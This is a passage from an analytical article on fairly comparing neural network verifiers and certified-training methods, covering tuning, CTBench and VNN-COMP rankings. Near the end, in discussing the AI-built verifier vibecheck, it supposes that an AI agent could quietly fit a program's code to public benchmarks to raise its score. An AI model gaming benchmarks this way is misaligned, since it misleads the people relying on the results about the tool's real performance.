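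Time limits matter too. The developers' ACAS Xu configuration that MathWorks reproduces changes its strategy after 20 seconds and again after 80. Those switching times make sense for VNN-COMP 2026, where the ACAS Xu instances had an average limit of about 116 seconds. A developer with 900 seconds available, as in the two papers by Duong's group, might well have scheduled the changes later. Extending the limit without changing the configuration gives the tool more time but doesn't ensure that it uses the time well.

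The most serious problem is that a tool's developers provide configurations only for benchmarks they have already worked on. Researchers often build new benchmarks because the old ones have become too easy or don't exercise the technique they want to test. On those benchmarks, the competitor has no configuration from its developers, while the new tool's developers can adjust their own program until it works.

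On established benchmarks, using the authors' own configuration can instead favor the older tool. NeuralSAT first appeared as a prototype with one fixed configuration and had to compete with α,β-CROWN, whose developers had been improving and tuning it for years. If such a prototype loses, a reader may conclude that the new idea is worse, when it might only need the same amount of tuning. A reviewer who insists on authors' configurations for every baseline but accepts defaults for the new tool can therefore reject a promising method.

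Developers' own settings may also leave a lot of room for improvement, as König's experiments with Venus showed. An "authors' configuration" is defined by who chose the values, so only further runs can establish how good they are.

### When no configuration exists

The most direct solution is to ask the developers which settings and version to use. The experimenters should send them a few sample instances that won't appear in the final test, because the developers might otherwise tune their tool on the problems that decide the comparison. The experimenters should also publish the configuration they receive. Some developers won't reply in time, and a paper can report that.

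If the experimenters have to choose a configuration themselves, they can start from the file for the most similar benchmark. They should compare the numbers of inputs and ReLUs as well as the images, because those numbers limit which methods are practical. For CIFAR_GDVB, a file for another set of convolutional CIFAR-10 networks would be a better starting point than one for ACAS Xu. The experimenters then need to adjust the batch size to their graphics card and any switching times to their time limit.

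Researchers running a competitor should try two or three of its developers' configuration files on practice instances before choosing one. A single file may not be enough for a benchmark as varied as MNIST_GDVB, where the largest network has about seven times as many neurons as the smallest. Using one configuration with mixed-integer tightening for the small networks and another without it for the large ones would be closer to what α,β-CROWN's developers do.

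A very simple verifier can help detect a bad choice of configuration. Konstantin Kaulen entered one, called SuperSimple, in VNN-COMP 2026. It runs a PGD attack, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN bounds, and gives up if these don't settle the question. In the report by Ladner and colleagues, Kaulen points out that a sophisticated verifier may be badly configured if SuperSimple solves the same problems faster. Likewise, if α,β-CROWN solves fewer instances with a borrowed configuration file than SuperSimple does, the experimenters should look for a different file before reporting results.

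Finally, a paper can report results for both the default and the tuned configuration, so readers can see how much the choice matters. On MNIST_GDVB, Duong and colleagues had apparently run both but gave a number only for the borrowed configuration. The choice of file would matter little if α,β-CROWN's default had proved 35 of the 51 properties, but if it had proved only 5, that would be important to anyone planning to use α,β-CROWN on a new network.

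## Do the rankings survive when every method gets equal treatment?

When no developer has published a configuration for a benchmark, experimenters can still treat the tools equally by leaving them all at their defaults or by putting the same effort into tuning each one. A large study of verifiers used the defaults. The most thorough attempts at equal tuning come from certified training, a related field in which researchers use verifiers to measure results.

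### Eight verifiers at their defaults

König, Bosman and colleagues (2024), in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, compared eight complete verifiers on 79 image classifiers, 41 for MNIST and 38 for CIFAR-10. They took the networks from earlier papers and public repositories and tested each on 100 images. The runs used about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time.

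König and colleagues ran every verifier with its default settings, because that is how practitioners typically use them. They also noted that tuning every verifier would take extra expertise and resources. Five verifiers ran on one processor core each, and three ran on a graphics card. Each had an hour per instance.

The table covers the plain ReLU networks at a perturbation size of 0.012, with 2,500 instances per dataset.

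| Dataset and hardware | Best tool | Solved by the best tool | Solved by any tool in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, processor | VeriNet | 1,799 | 1,913 |
| CIFAR-10, processor | Neurify | 915 | 972 |
| MNIST, graphics card | β-CROWN | 2,247 | 2,308 |
| CIFAR-10, graphics card | BaDNB | 2,332 | 2,364 |

Each row has a different winner, so no tool was best overall. Changing the perturbation size also changed the rankings. On MNIST, Marabou did much worse than most other processor-based tools at small perturbations but matched or beat them at large ones.

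Speed explains only part of these results. BaDNB left 1,312 MNIST instances unsolved, which König and colleagues attribute to unsupported network structures and unspecified technical faults. On CIFAR-10, most failures of β-CROWN and MN-BaB were undefined errors. When the researchers cut the time limit for the GPU tools to about 77 seconds to account for the hardware's higher price, β-CROWN solved 2,245 MNIST instances, only two fewer than it had with nearly an hour more per instance.

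Treating tools alike can put one of them at a disadvantage. The five processor-based tools ran through DNNV, a program that converts networks and properties into each verifier's input format. DNNV's copy of VeriNet lagged behind the standalone version, and some of the errors might not have occurred outside DNNV. König and colleagues accepted this because DNNV supports the widest range of networks.

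### Measuring what each tool adds

A tool that solves few instances can still be useful if no other tool solves them. To measure this, König and colleagues let s(V) be the number of instances that at least one tool in the set V solves. The marginal contribution of a tool v is

MC(v) = s(V) − s(V without v),

which is the number of instances that only v solves. Two strong but similar tools can both score zero, because each solves what the other would have added.

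The Shapley value corrects for this. Imagine adding n tools to an empty set one at a time and crediting each with the instances that no earlier tool solved. A tool's Shapley value is its average credit over all n! possible orders:

φ(v) = (1/n!) · Σ [s(v and the tools before it) − s(the tools before v)], summed over all orders.

When tools are scored by the number of instances solved, the Shapley value gives each instance one point and splits it equally among the tools that solve it. Suppose tools A and B both solve instances 1 to 4, and tool C solves only instance 5. Their marginal contributions are 0, 0 and 1, so C looks like the only useful tool. Their Shapley values are 2, 2 and 1.

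Among the GPU-based verifiers on MNIST, β-CROWN solved the most instances and had the largest share of the Shapley values (42%), but its share of the marginal contributions rounded to zero. MN-BaB solved fewer instances but had 69% of the marginal contributions.

König and colleagues conclude that the best verifiers strongly complement one another. The best tool does change from row to row, which supports this, but within each row it solved between 94% and 99% of the instances that at least one tool in its group solved. VeriNet and nnenum, run side by side for half an hour each, together solved 1,817 MNIST instances, compared with 1,799 for VeriNet alone in an hour. On CIFAR-10, Neurify and VeriNet together solved 963, compared with 915 for Neurify alone.

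The researchers then applied the same measures to the results of VNN-COMP 2022, where developers had adapted their tools to the benchmarks. Among the graphics-card tools, β-CROWN now dominated almost everywhere. König and colleagues think the size and diversity of the benchmarks most likely explain the difference, because the competition had only 17 networks for this kind of problem. But the tools' settings had also changed. Running the tuned tools on all 79 networks would help separate the two explanations, but nobody has reported doing so.

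With default settings, all the tools are equally untuned, but some tools' defaults may suit the networks better than others'. The study therefore can't show which verifier has the best algorithm.

### Certified training and CTBench

Certified training produces networks whose robustness is easier to prove. The basic method, interval bound propagation (IBP), computes the range of each neuron from the ranges in the layer before it. For example, if y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and both inputs lie between −1 and 1, then the sum lies between −2 and 2, the ReLU's output between 0 and 2, and y between 0 and 2. During training, IBP uses these ranges to compute an upper limit on the network's worst error near each image, and adjusts the weights to reduce that limit.

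IBP's ranges are loose, which makes the training overly cautious. Newer methods relax it. SABR applies IBP only to a small box around a point that an attack has found. MTL-IBP mixes two losses, one from IBP and one from an attack:

loss = (1 − τ) × attack loss + τ × IBP loss.

Researchers judge a method by two percentages. Natural accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier also proves that no allowed perturbation changes the answer.

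In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) argued that papers in this field had compared methods unfairly. Because training and verification take a long time, researchers usually copied competitors' figures, even when the verifier and time limit differed. They also tuned their own methods too little, often stopping once they had beaten the baselines.

In CTBench, Mao and colleagues put six methods into one program, trained the same network architecture with each, and tuned each method's parameters. They checked all the networks with the verifier MN-BaB, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image. The table compares IBP with the best of four newer methods (SABR, TAPS, STAPS and MTL-IBP). Each cell gives the published figure and then the CTBench figure.

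| Dataset and perturbation size | IBP, certified accuracy (%) | Best newer method (%) | Lead over IBP (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.95 → 98.26 | 98.39 → 98.52 | 0.44 → 0.26 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.10 → 93.80 | 93.62 → 93.95 | 0.52 → 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 52.85 → 55.99 | 63.24 → 64.41 | 10.39 → 8.42 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.97 → 35.28 | 35.44 → 35.41 | 0.47 → 0.13 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 17.87 → 19.82 | 26.09 → 27.73 | 8.22 → 7.91 |

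On MNIST at 0.3, IBP in CTBench beat every published result of the newer methods. The best newer method's lead over IBP fell from 52 images out of 10,000 in the published results to 15 in CTBench, and IBP moved ahead of SABR and STAPS, which had beaten it in the literature. But on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the newer methods kept about four-fifths of their lead over IBP, and all six methods finished in the published order.

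Besides changing the tuning, Mao and colleagues used a common training schedule and corrected faults in how earlier programs handled batch normalisation, a step that rescales values inside the network. The table therefore shows the combined effect of all these changes, and we can't tell from it how much came from better parameter values.

### Comparing whole trade-off curves

A training method can usually gain certified accuracy by giving up some natural accuracy. CTBench tuned for certified accuracy, so MTL-IBP's natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 fell from the published 80.11% to 78.82% as its certified accuracy rose. A researcher who cares more about natural accuracy might prefer the published network.

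*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) compares each method's curve of trade-offs between natural and certified accuracy, instead of a single configuration per method. One configuration dominates another if it is at least as good on both accuracies and better on at least one. The curve, called the method's Pareto front, consists of the configurations that no other configuration of that method dominates.

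Kaulen and colleagues used an optimisation program to run three searches of 100 trials each for every method on every benchmark. They count up to 250 evaluations in CTBench's grid search, which tries combinations of listed values. All methods shared ten parameters, such as the learning rate and the length of the training phases, and each had a few of its own. Running a complete verifier in every trial would have been too slow, so the searches used quick bounds to estimate certified accuracy. The researchers then ran α,β-CROWN, a complete verifier, on a selection of the best networks.

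They kept α,β-CROWN's standard settings, except for the batch size, because tuned settings might have suited the networks from one training method better than those from another. The standard settings could also favour one method, but at least nobody had chosen them with these networks in mind.

The next table shows the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with the natural accuracy of the same network in brackets.

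| Method | Published | CTBench | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 52.85 (66.84) | 55.99 (67.49) | 55.99 (69.18) |
| CROWN-IBP | 53.97 (71.52) | 57.11 (67.60) | 60.94 (76.33) |
| SABR | 62.84 (79.24) | 63.61 (77.86) | 64.49 (79.90) |
| MTL-IBP | 63.24 (80.11) | 64.41 (78.82) | 64.61 (79.10) |

In the published figures, MTL-IBP beats SABR on both certified and natural accuracy. After the new search, one SABR network reached 64.11% certified and 81.96% natural accuracy, beating the published MTL-IBP result on both. MTL-IBP still has the highest certified accuracy, but by only 0.12 points, so the choice between the two methods depends on which accuracy a user values more.

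CROWN-IBP, an older method that combines IBP with CROWN's tighter bounds, changed most. Its gap to MTL-IBP shrank from 9.3 points in the literature to 7.3 in CTBench and 3.7 in the new study. The switch of verifier can't explain the drop from 7.3 to 3.7, because attacks in CTBench had found counterexamples on so many images that no verifier could have certified the CROWN-IBP network on more than 57.28% of them. But part of the gain may come from the method itself, because Kaulen and colleagues left out loss fusion, a shortcut CTBench had used to save computation.

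The published configurations were often under-tuned, and so were some of CTBench's. On TinyImageNet, SABR's certified accuracy rose from 20.96% in CTBench to 28.86%, and its natural accuracy by ten points. To check that their software wasn't responsible for such gains, Kaulen and colleagues used it to retrain published CIFAR-10 configurations and got results similar to the originals.

How much of the claimed progress remained depended on the perturbation size. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, all four methods had best certified accuracies between 34.8% and 35.7%, and IBP was among the best choices for users who wanted high natural accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large perturbations has stalled. At small perturbations, the newer methods kept a clear lead over IBP, and their natural accuracy was higher than previously reported. The researchers treat differences of up to half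 a percentage point as ties, because repeated training runs varied by about that much. By this standard, only the two large leads of the five in the CTBench table remain.

Both studies chose parameters on the same images they used for the final results, which was common practice in the field. Kaulen and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 search using 20% of the training images as a separate validation set. At 2/255, the resulting curves were worse throughout. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance. If the networks in this test trained on only the remaining 80% of the images, the smaller training set could explain some of the drop.

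### How far this carries over to verifiers

These are results about training methods. They don't show that any particular verifier's published lead is too large.

However, some of the causes, such as copied figures and untuned baselines, also appear in verifier papers. So small leads between verifiers are probably fragile too, and large ones probably shrink, usually without disappearing.

It is harder to infer the size of the effect for verifiers from results on training methods. Tuning a training method produces a different network, while tuning a verifier changes how quickly it can answer a fixed question. A verifier may also face instances so different that no single configuration suits them all, as König found when tuning MIPVerify. The gains from tuning a verifier can also be much larger than a few percentage points, as they were for Venus.

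Nobody seems to have published a study that tunes several verifiers equally thoroughly. Spek tried to tune four under the same budget, but a software fault may have left them all on their default settings. Kaulen and colleagues mention that Kaulen and Hoos have tuned α,β-CROWN automatically, but a fair ranking requires tuning its competitors in the same way.

### A protocol for tuning every verifier

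In *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration*, Eggensperger, Lindauer and Hutter (2017) argue that a comparison is unfair unless the experimenters tune every algorithm in it. Their advice concerns solvers in general, but it adapts easily to verifiers:

1. Divide the instances into a tuning set and a test set before the first run. If the paper makes claims about new networks, the two sets should contain different networks, not just different images.
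2. Write down which options the configurator may change in each tool, and over what ranges. The ranges should include the defaults and any values the developers have published.
3. Give every tool the same tuning budget, and state it.
4. Run each tool's default and tuned configurations on the test set, and report both.
5. Publish the configuration files and the search spaces, so that others can repeat the tuning as well as the final runs.

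A separate test set matters even if a verifier never gives a wrong answer. Suppose ten configurations would each solve 60% of instances in the long run, and an experimenter tries them all on the same 50 test instances. If their successes were independent, the best of the ten would solve about 71% by luck alone. Real configurations of one tool tend to solve the same instances, so the overestimate would be smaller, but it always favours the tool given more trials.

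The experimenters also have to check the verifiers' answers. Eggensperger and colleagues have seen even commercial solvers return wrong results, ignore time limits and report negative running times under rarely used combinations of options. A configurator that optimizes for speed will select a setting that makes a verifier wrongly report "proved" after one second. Including instances with known counterexamples in the tuning set would expose some of these settings.

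### Objections to equal tuning

Equal tuning takes a lot of computing time. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255 alone, Kaulen and colleagues list about 877 hours of search and 3,883 hours of verification across the four methods, which would take more than six months on one high-end graphics card. They worry that these computing demands could restrict the field to groups with large clusters.

Some of the compute time spent on tuning is avoidable. Cutting the verifier's time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds reduced the verification time for SABR from 1,585 to 227 hours and left the CIFAR-10 curves almost unchanged. Reducing the number of trials hurt the results more. When tuning a verifier for speed, a configurator can also stop bad runs early. If the best configuration so far solves an instance in 10 seconds, there is little point in running another on it for an hour.

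It is also unclear what an equal budget means. With the same number of trials, the search took 96 hours for IBP and 318 for CROWN-IBP. With equal hours, IBP could have run more than three times as many trials as CROWN-IBP. Stopping earlier would also have affected some methods more than others. Between trials 75 and 100, the area under CROWN-IBP's curve on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 grew by almost 3%, while MTL-IBP's didn't grow.

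Methods with more parameters complicate this further. In CTBench, the listed values for two parameters that all methods share give 24 combinations. TAPS has another parameter with six values, which makes 144. Verifiers also differ in this way. Spek's search space for Oval-BaB had almost three times as many options as the one for α,β-CROWN. An equal budget covers a smaller space more thoroughly, but a larger budget for the more complicated tool gives it an advantage for being complicated. Reporting results at several budgets would let readers see whether the ranking depends on the budget.

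The influence of whoever defines the search space is the hardest problem to remove. For CTBench, Mao and colleagues used "human knowledge" to narrow the search space, and their grid capped the training weight on ordinary, unperturbed images at 30%. Kaulen and colleagues allowed any share. Their CROWN-IBP network with the highest certified accuracy ended its training-schedule transition with more than 60% of the weight on ordinary images, so CTBench's search could not have found it.

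A published search space may also be incomplete. CTBench lists six standard values, all above zero, for the strength of a penalty on large weights, but its best certified-training configurations for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 set the strength to zero.

Experimenters comparing verifiers will usually know their own tool's useful options but have to guess at a competitor's. They could ask each tool's developers to write or check its search space. The developers of the solvers Lingeling and Clasp already publish search spaces for their tools.

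### Changing one thing in one verifier

Researchers testing a new technique can avoid most of these problems by adding it to an existing verifier and changing nothing else. Elsaleh and colleagues did this with Marabou, and Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) did it with α,β-CROWN in *Clip-and-Verify*.

Their technique reuses information that branch and bound normally throws away. Suppose the verifier has to prove f(x) > 0 on a square where x₁ and x₂ both run from −1 to 1, and bound propagation gives

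f(x) ≥ x₁ + x₂ + 1.

The lower bound reaches −1 in one corner, so the proof fails and the verifier would normally split the whole square. But the bound already proves the property wherever x₁ + x₂ + 1 is positive, so only points with x₁ + x₂ ≤ −1 remain. Both inputs are at least −1, so neither can be above 0 at those points. The verifier can therefore shrink the square to the quarter where both inputs lie between −1 and 0, and continue from there.

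This version is called relaxed clipping. Complete clipping uses the same inequalities to tighten the limits on individual neurons directly, which takes more computation.

Zhou and colleagues tested plain β-CROWN bounds and BICCOS bounds, which add cutting planes, each with and without clipping. All four setups used the same hardware, branching and time limits. The table gives the number of properties each setup proved.

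| Benchmark | β-CROWN | With clipping | BICCOS | With clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20 | 22 | 25 | 27 |
| cifar10-resnet | 60 | 63 | 63 | 64 |
| cifar100-2024 | 119 | 126 | 121 | 131 |
| tinyimagenet-2024 | 135 | 140 | 138 | 144 |
| Total | 334 | 351 | 347 | 366 |

Clipping added 17 proofs to the weaker setup and 19 to the stronger one, BICCOS. These two results are better evidence for clipping than a single comparison, because a technique that only made up for loose bounds should have helped BICCOS less. Neither comparison required configuring a competing tool, and any poor setting in α,β-CROWN affected both sides of each comparison.

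The same paper lists results for other verifiers, but Zhou and colleagues copied them from the VNN-COMP 2021, 2022 and 2024 reports, so those results can't support the same kind of conclusion.

Keeping the old settings can put a new technique at a disadvantage. A different batch size or number of gradient steps might have worked better with the tighter bounds, but nobody looked for one. The comparison could also favor clipping, which adds choices of its own, as the benchmarks with input splitting show.

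| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping, improved order | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 142.3 million (115 s) | 66.4 million (98 s) | 5.3 million (84 s) |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million (281 s) | 2.6 million (150 s) | 1.5 million (169 s) |
| nn4sys | 4.4 million (1,581 s) | 2.3 million (1,166 s) | 2.1 million (2,846 s) |

The cells give the number of subproblems, with the total time for the proved instances in brackets. The "improved order" splits each box before clipping it. Complete clipping always left the fewest subproblems, but on nn4sys it took 80% longer than no clipping. A researcher who picked the faster version for each benchmark after seeing these times would be tuning on the test instances. The times without clipping may come from another machine, since the paper marks that row like the ones it copied from the VNN-COMP 2024 report.

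On harder problems, whether α,β-CROWN finds a proof at all depends on the clipping setting. In one task, checking that a controller keeps a simulated quadrotor stable, it ran out of time after three days without clipping, but finished in about 58 hours with relaxed clipping and about 22 hours with complete clipping. On a version of the task with a larger region, it finished only with complete clipping.

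As with the Marabou experiment, these results don't rank α,β-CROWN against other verifiers. They also don't show how much clipping would help NeuralSAT or PyRAT.

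## How far do competitions remedy the problem?

In a competition, the developers of each verifier choose its settings, so nobody has to guess how to configure a rival's program. VNN-COMP has worked this way from the start, and researchers often borrow its scripts for their own papers. But some teams put more effort into tuning than others, and the winning settings may be of little use on a different network.

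### How an entry runs

For VNN-COMP 2026, researchers proposed benchmarks from April to June, and teams submitted their tools by mid-July. Each team wrote scripts that install its verifier (including any licences), prepare it for an instance and run it. The organisers ran these scripts on a rented Amazon machine of the type the team had chosen. They gave each run a network file, a property file and a time limit.

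A script that receives the network file can look up settings made for that network. So when Ladner and colleagues write that the tool authors provided the parameters, they may mean one configuration for all networks or a separate one for each.

A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and it loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers rescale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, count negative totals as zero, and add up the scores across benchmarks.

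### The rules on tuning since 2020

Brix, Müller and colleagues trace the early rules in their report on the first three years. The table covers the later reports.

| Year | Tuning and test instances |
|---|---|
| 2020 | Each team ran its own tool and reported the results |
| 2021 | The organisers ran the tools; teams could tune for each benchmark; the organisers encouraged new random instances |
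| 2022 | Random instances became compulsory; in practice, teams could still tune for each network |
| 2023 | No new rule on tuning; the bonus for speed ended and the penalty for a wrong answer rose |
| 2024 | No new rule on tuning; the teams' votes now divided the benchmarks into a regular and an extended track |
| 2025 | No new rule on tuning |
| 2026 | No new rule on tuning; a stricter check of counterexamples |

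Random instances usually pair the same networks with new images. The OVAL21 benchmark, for example, has three CIFAR-10 networks and ten randomly drawn images for each. A team can't know which images will be drawn, so it can't pick settings to suit them. But it has the three networks in advance and can spend weeks tuning on them with images it draws itself. The test then shows how well the settings work on new images, but not whether they would suit another network.

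Some benchmarks leave nothing to draw. ACAS Xu, for instance, has the same 186 instances every year.

Teams used this freedom openly. In the 2022 report by Müller and colleagues, the developers of MN-BaB, which came second, say they picked its verification mode by hand for each benchmark or network type. The modes included ordinary branch and bound, splitting the input box, and a full mixed-integer encoding. The developers also switched between 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. The developers of VeraPak, which tests a grid of points, set the grid spacing to 1/256 for image classifiers and to a thousandth of each input's range for everything else.

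The later reports show little change. Participants chose their parameters before the final test sets became public, according to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023), *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 report omits the words about timing. This may not reflect a change of policy, since the rules printed in these reports don't mention tuning in any year.

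Every competition report from 2022 to 2026 lists "the reduction of tool tuning" among the ideas for future competitions, but none of the five conclusions explains how to achieve it.

### Scoring rules that affect the choice of settings

In 2022, the speed bonus gave teams a reason to look for settings that solved easy instances a few seconds sooner. Since 2023, only the number of correct answers within the time limit has counted, so teams can concentrate on hard instances.

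The penalty for a wrong answer discourages risky settings, such as low-precision arithmetic that lets rounding errors through. Suppose a risky setting turns some "unknown" results into answers, and a share p of those answers is wrong. Each new answer then earns an average of

10(1 − p) − 150p = 10 − 160p points,

which is positive only if p is below 1/16, or about 6%. With the 2022 penalty of 100 points, and leaving the speed bonus aside, the limit was 1/11, or about 9%.

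This calculation assumes that someone notices the error. If a tool wrongly reports that a property holds, the organisers usually find out only when another tool produces a counterexample. On the 2026 benchmark of vision transformers, a verifier called ACT reported proving all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. No tool found a counterexample, so all of ACT's answers counted. They may all be correct, but ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, and the competition doesn't yet require a proof that a separate program could check. Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a longer-term goal. Until they are required, a setting that makes a tool unsound could raise its score on any benchmark where counterexamples are rare or hard to find.

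### Unequal effort and faulty entries

The 2026 α,β-CROWN team lists nine members and thanks five other people who worked on the verifier that year. Agate, SobolBox and SuperSimple each had one developer. All four teams could tune for every benchmark, but nine people can try many more settings than one person. In this respect the competition resembles a paper in which each tool has a different tuning budget, but nobody records the budgets in the competition.

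Established teams have also had more time to tune their tools. Fifteen of the 24 benchmarks in the 2026 regular track have a year from 2022 to 2024 in their names. A team that has entered since then has had at least two years to find good settings for them, while a newcomer may have had a few months.

Participants also help choose the benchmarks. Teams may propose them, and a benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it. Six of the nine organisers who wrote the 2026 report entered tools, although none is listed as a member of the winning team. Proposing a benchmark doesn't guarantee success on it. The verifier CORA came eighth on the benchmark that its own team had proposed. α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer and came second on SoundnessBench, which its own developers built with hidden counterexamples to expose unsound verifiers.

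Developers can also make mistakes that hurt their own tools' results, as the α,β-CROWN team did in 2022 when its entry failed to save a counterexample. In 2023, NeuralSAT lost points on 35 instances because it misread the constraints of one benchmark. In 2024, it finished last in the regular track with a score of zero. Brix and colleagues later noted that NeuralSAT and CORA had lost points for correct results in an unexpected format, and they added a corrected ranking to the 2024 report.

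The clearest case from 2026 is Agate. A last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples made them invalid, and the organisers counted 955 incorrect results. Agate scored zero, so readers can learn almost nothing about its algorithm from the score. A failure that produces no incorrect results is easier to miss. On a benchmark of networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft components, CORA proved all 45 true properties but refuted none of the 17 false ones, while eight other tools each refuted all 17. CORA lost no points for wrong answers, so it must have returned "unknown" or run out of time. An unsuitable setting, a fault in a script or a weak search could each explain this.

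In a competition such mistakes are at least the developers' own, but readers who look only at the ranking will still misjudge the tool.

### Reruns, users and missing tools

In their report on the competition's first three years, Brix, Müller and colleagues acknowledged two limits. The first is that the organisers can't meaningfully rerun a heavily tuned tool on another year's benchmarks. A 2022 entry has no settings for a network from 2026, so a poor result wouldn't show whether the old algorithm was weak or lacked suitable settings. The same problem arises when a new tool runs on old benchmarks that its developers never tuned it for.

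This makes progress in the field hard to measure. ACAS Xu allows a limited comparison because its instances and 116-second time limit were the same in 2023 and 2026. The table shows how many of the 186 instances each tool solved.

| Tool | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 186 | 183 |
| α,β-CROWN | 185 | 186 |
| NeuralSAT | 184 | 183 |
| PyRAT | 182 | 186 |
| NNV | 95 | 177 |

nnenum and NeuralSAT solved slightly fewer instances than three years earlier. They proved at least as many properties as before, and lost ground only on counterexamples. Stricter checking may be the reason. In 2026 the organisers no longer accepted an input that lay even slightly outside the permitted region.

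NNV improved most, and its history resembles a test of tuning. In the 2023 report by Brix and colleagues, NNV's developers say they used the same approach for all properties, with "no fine-tuning for individual benchmarks". NNV finished sixth of seven tools. From 2024 on, the developers adapted the method to each benchmark, for example by starting with an exact analysis on small networks and an approximate one on large networks. NNV then came fifth three years in a row, the last time among 13 tools.

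Tuning probably helped NNV improve between 2023 and 2026, but other things also changed. The 2023 entry gave 35 wrong answers, 27 of them on the aircraft-component benchmark, where they reduced its score to zero. The 2026 entry solved all 62 instances of that benchmark. A bug fix could explain that improvement without any tuning. The developers also released a new version of NNV between the two entries. To isolate the effect of tuning, they would have to run the 2026 code with a single method for all benchmarks.

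The second limit is that users without inside knowledge of a tool may not reach the performance it showed in the competition. Sometimes they can't get the program at all. VeriNet came third in 2022, but Müller and colleagues could link only to an older copy because its developers hadn't released the competition version. PyRAT, third in 2026, is closed source, although its developers now offer a free academic licence for research.

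Entry is also voluntary. MN-BaB and VeriNet, second and third in 2022, didn't take part in any of the next four competitions. Marabou came second in 2023 and third in 2024, but didn't enter in 2025 or 2026. A high place in 2026 therefore shows only that a tool beat that year's other entrants, not that it would beat Marabou or MN-BaB with equally careful settings. Their absence isn't evidence that they have fallen behind.

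### VNN-COMP 2026

Thirteen tools from eleven teams took part in 2026. The table shows five of them in the regular track, where the highest possible score was 2,400.

| Place | Tool | Score | Proved | Refuted | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| 2 | vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
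| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

α,β-CROWN had the best or joint best score on 21 of the 24 benchmarks. It also scored the full 600 points in the extended track, where four of the six benchmarks were new, so its lead doesn't depend only on settings that its developers had refined over several years. They still had some weeks to tune it for the new benchmarks, so the result is little evidence of how the tool performs with its default settings.

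One new benchmark comes close to answering that question. Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN in its standard configuration on 60,000 robustness properties of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. He then sorted the properties by running time and drew 60 of them. The standard configuration had solved 24 of these within 100 seconds and 18 more within 1,000 seconds, and failed on the other 18. In the competition, where the limit averaged 360 seconds, the developers' entry solved 38.

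With a limit of 360 seconds on Kaulen's machine, the standard configuration would have solved between 24 and 42 of the 60 instances. The competition entry might therefore have solved as many as 14 more instances because of its settings, or it might have done slightly worse than the standard configuration. A second run on the competition's machine would have shown which.

**vibecheck** scored 97% of the winner's points. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming agent, mostly with the model Opus 4.8. It combines known techniques, including bound propagation, mixed-integer programming and an optimisation of the α's similar to α-CROWN's, with its own branch-and-bound solver for graphics cards. Wehbe, Bak and Eli Pregerson also entered Bak's older verifier nnenum, which came eleventh with 489.3 points on a machine without a graphics card.

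A new team evidently doesn't need years of experience with its own tool to compete with α,β-CROWN. It is less clear how much tuning went into vibecheck, because its description doesn't mention whether the settings differ between benchmarks. An AI agent can also fit a program to public benchmarks by changing its code instead of a configuration file and keeping whatever solves more instances, which would be hard for an outsider to see.

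Vibecheck's scores were not clearly lower on new benchmarks than on old ones. They should have been lower if it had fitted the old ones too closely. Among the new benchmarks, it reached 76% of the best score on a variant of ACAS Xu, 87% on Kaulen's benchmark, and 100% on two others in the extended track. But it reached only 56% on the vision transformers and 61% on a set of traffic-sign networks, both of which date from 2023.

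The speed of this project also weakens a common excuse for untuned baselines, that learning a competitor's options takes too long. If an agent can help two people build a verifier this good in two months, it can probably also help them read a competitor's documentation and try its settings.

According to its developers, NeuralSAT needs no tuning, so its results are the most direct test of how such a tool performs. It came within two points of α,β-CROWN on ten of the 24 benchmarks, but most of these were also easy for the other leading tools, so tuning could make little difference. NeuralSAT fell behind on harder image benchmarks, solving 137 instances on CIFAR-100 and 136 on TinyImageNet, compared with 160 and 177 for α,β-CROWN.

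These gaps might come from tuning or from better algorithms, but they make up a small part of the difference in the final scores. About 380 of the 620 points between the two tools come from four benchmarks on which NeuralSAT scored nothing. It solved no instances on two of them, and on the other two it lost more points for wrong answers than it earned for correct ones.

The worst case was safeNLP, a benchmark of networks that classify sentences, where NeuralSAT gave 963 correct answers and 86 wrong ones. Its total was

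963 × 10 − 86 × 150 = −3,270 points,

which counted as zero. Had the wrong answers on both benchmarks been "unknown" instead, NeuralSAT would have scored about 1,866 and overtaken PyRAT for third place. The 86 errors were probably counterexamples that failed the new check, because together with the 573 valid ones they nearly match the 662 false properties in the benchmark. If so, fourth place reflects how NeuralSAT handles its output more than its lack of tuning.

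NeuralSAT came second in 2025, with 1,430.2 of 1,600 points and five wrong answers. The 2025 and 2026 reports list the same commit for it, so its fall to fourth place in 2026 may have happened without any change to the program. However, the listings aren't entirely reliable. The 2024 and 2025 reports also list the same commit for CORA, but link to two different repositories.

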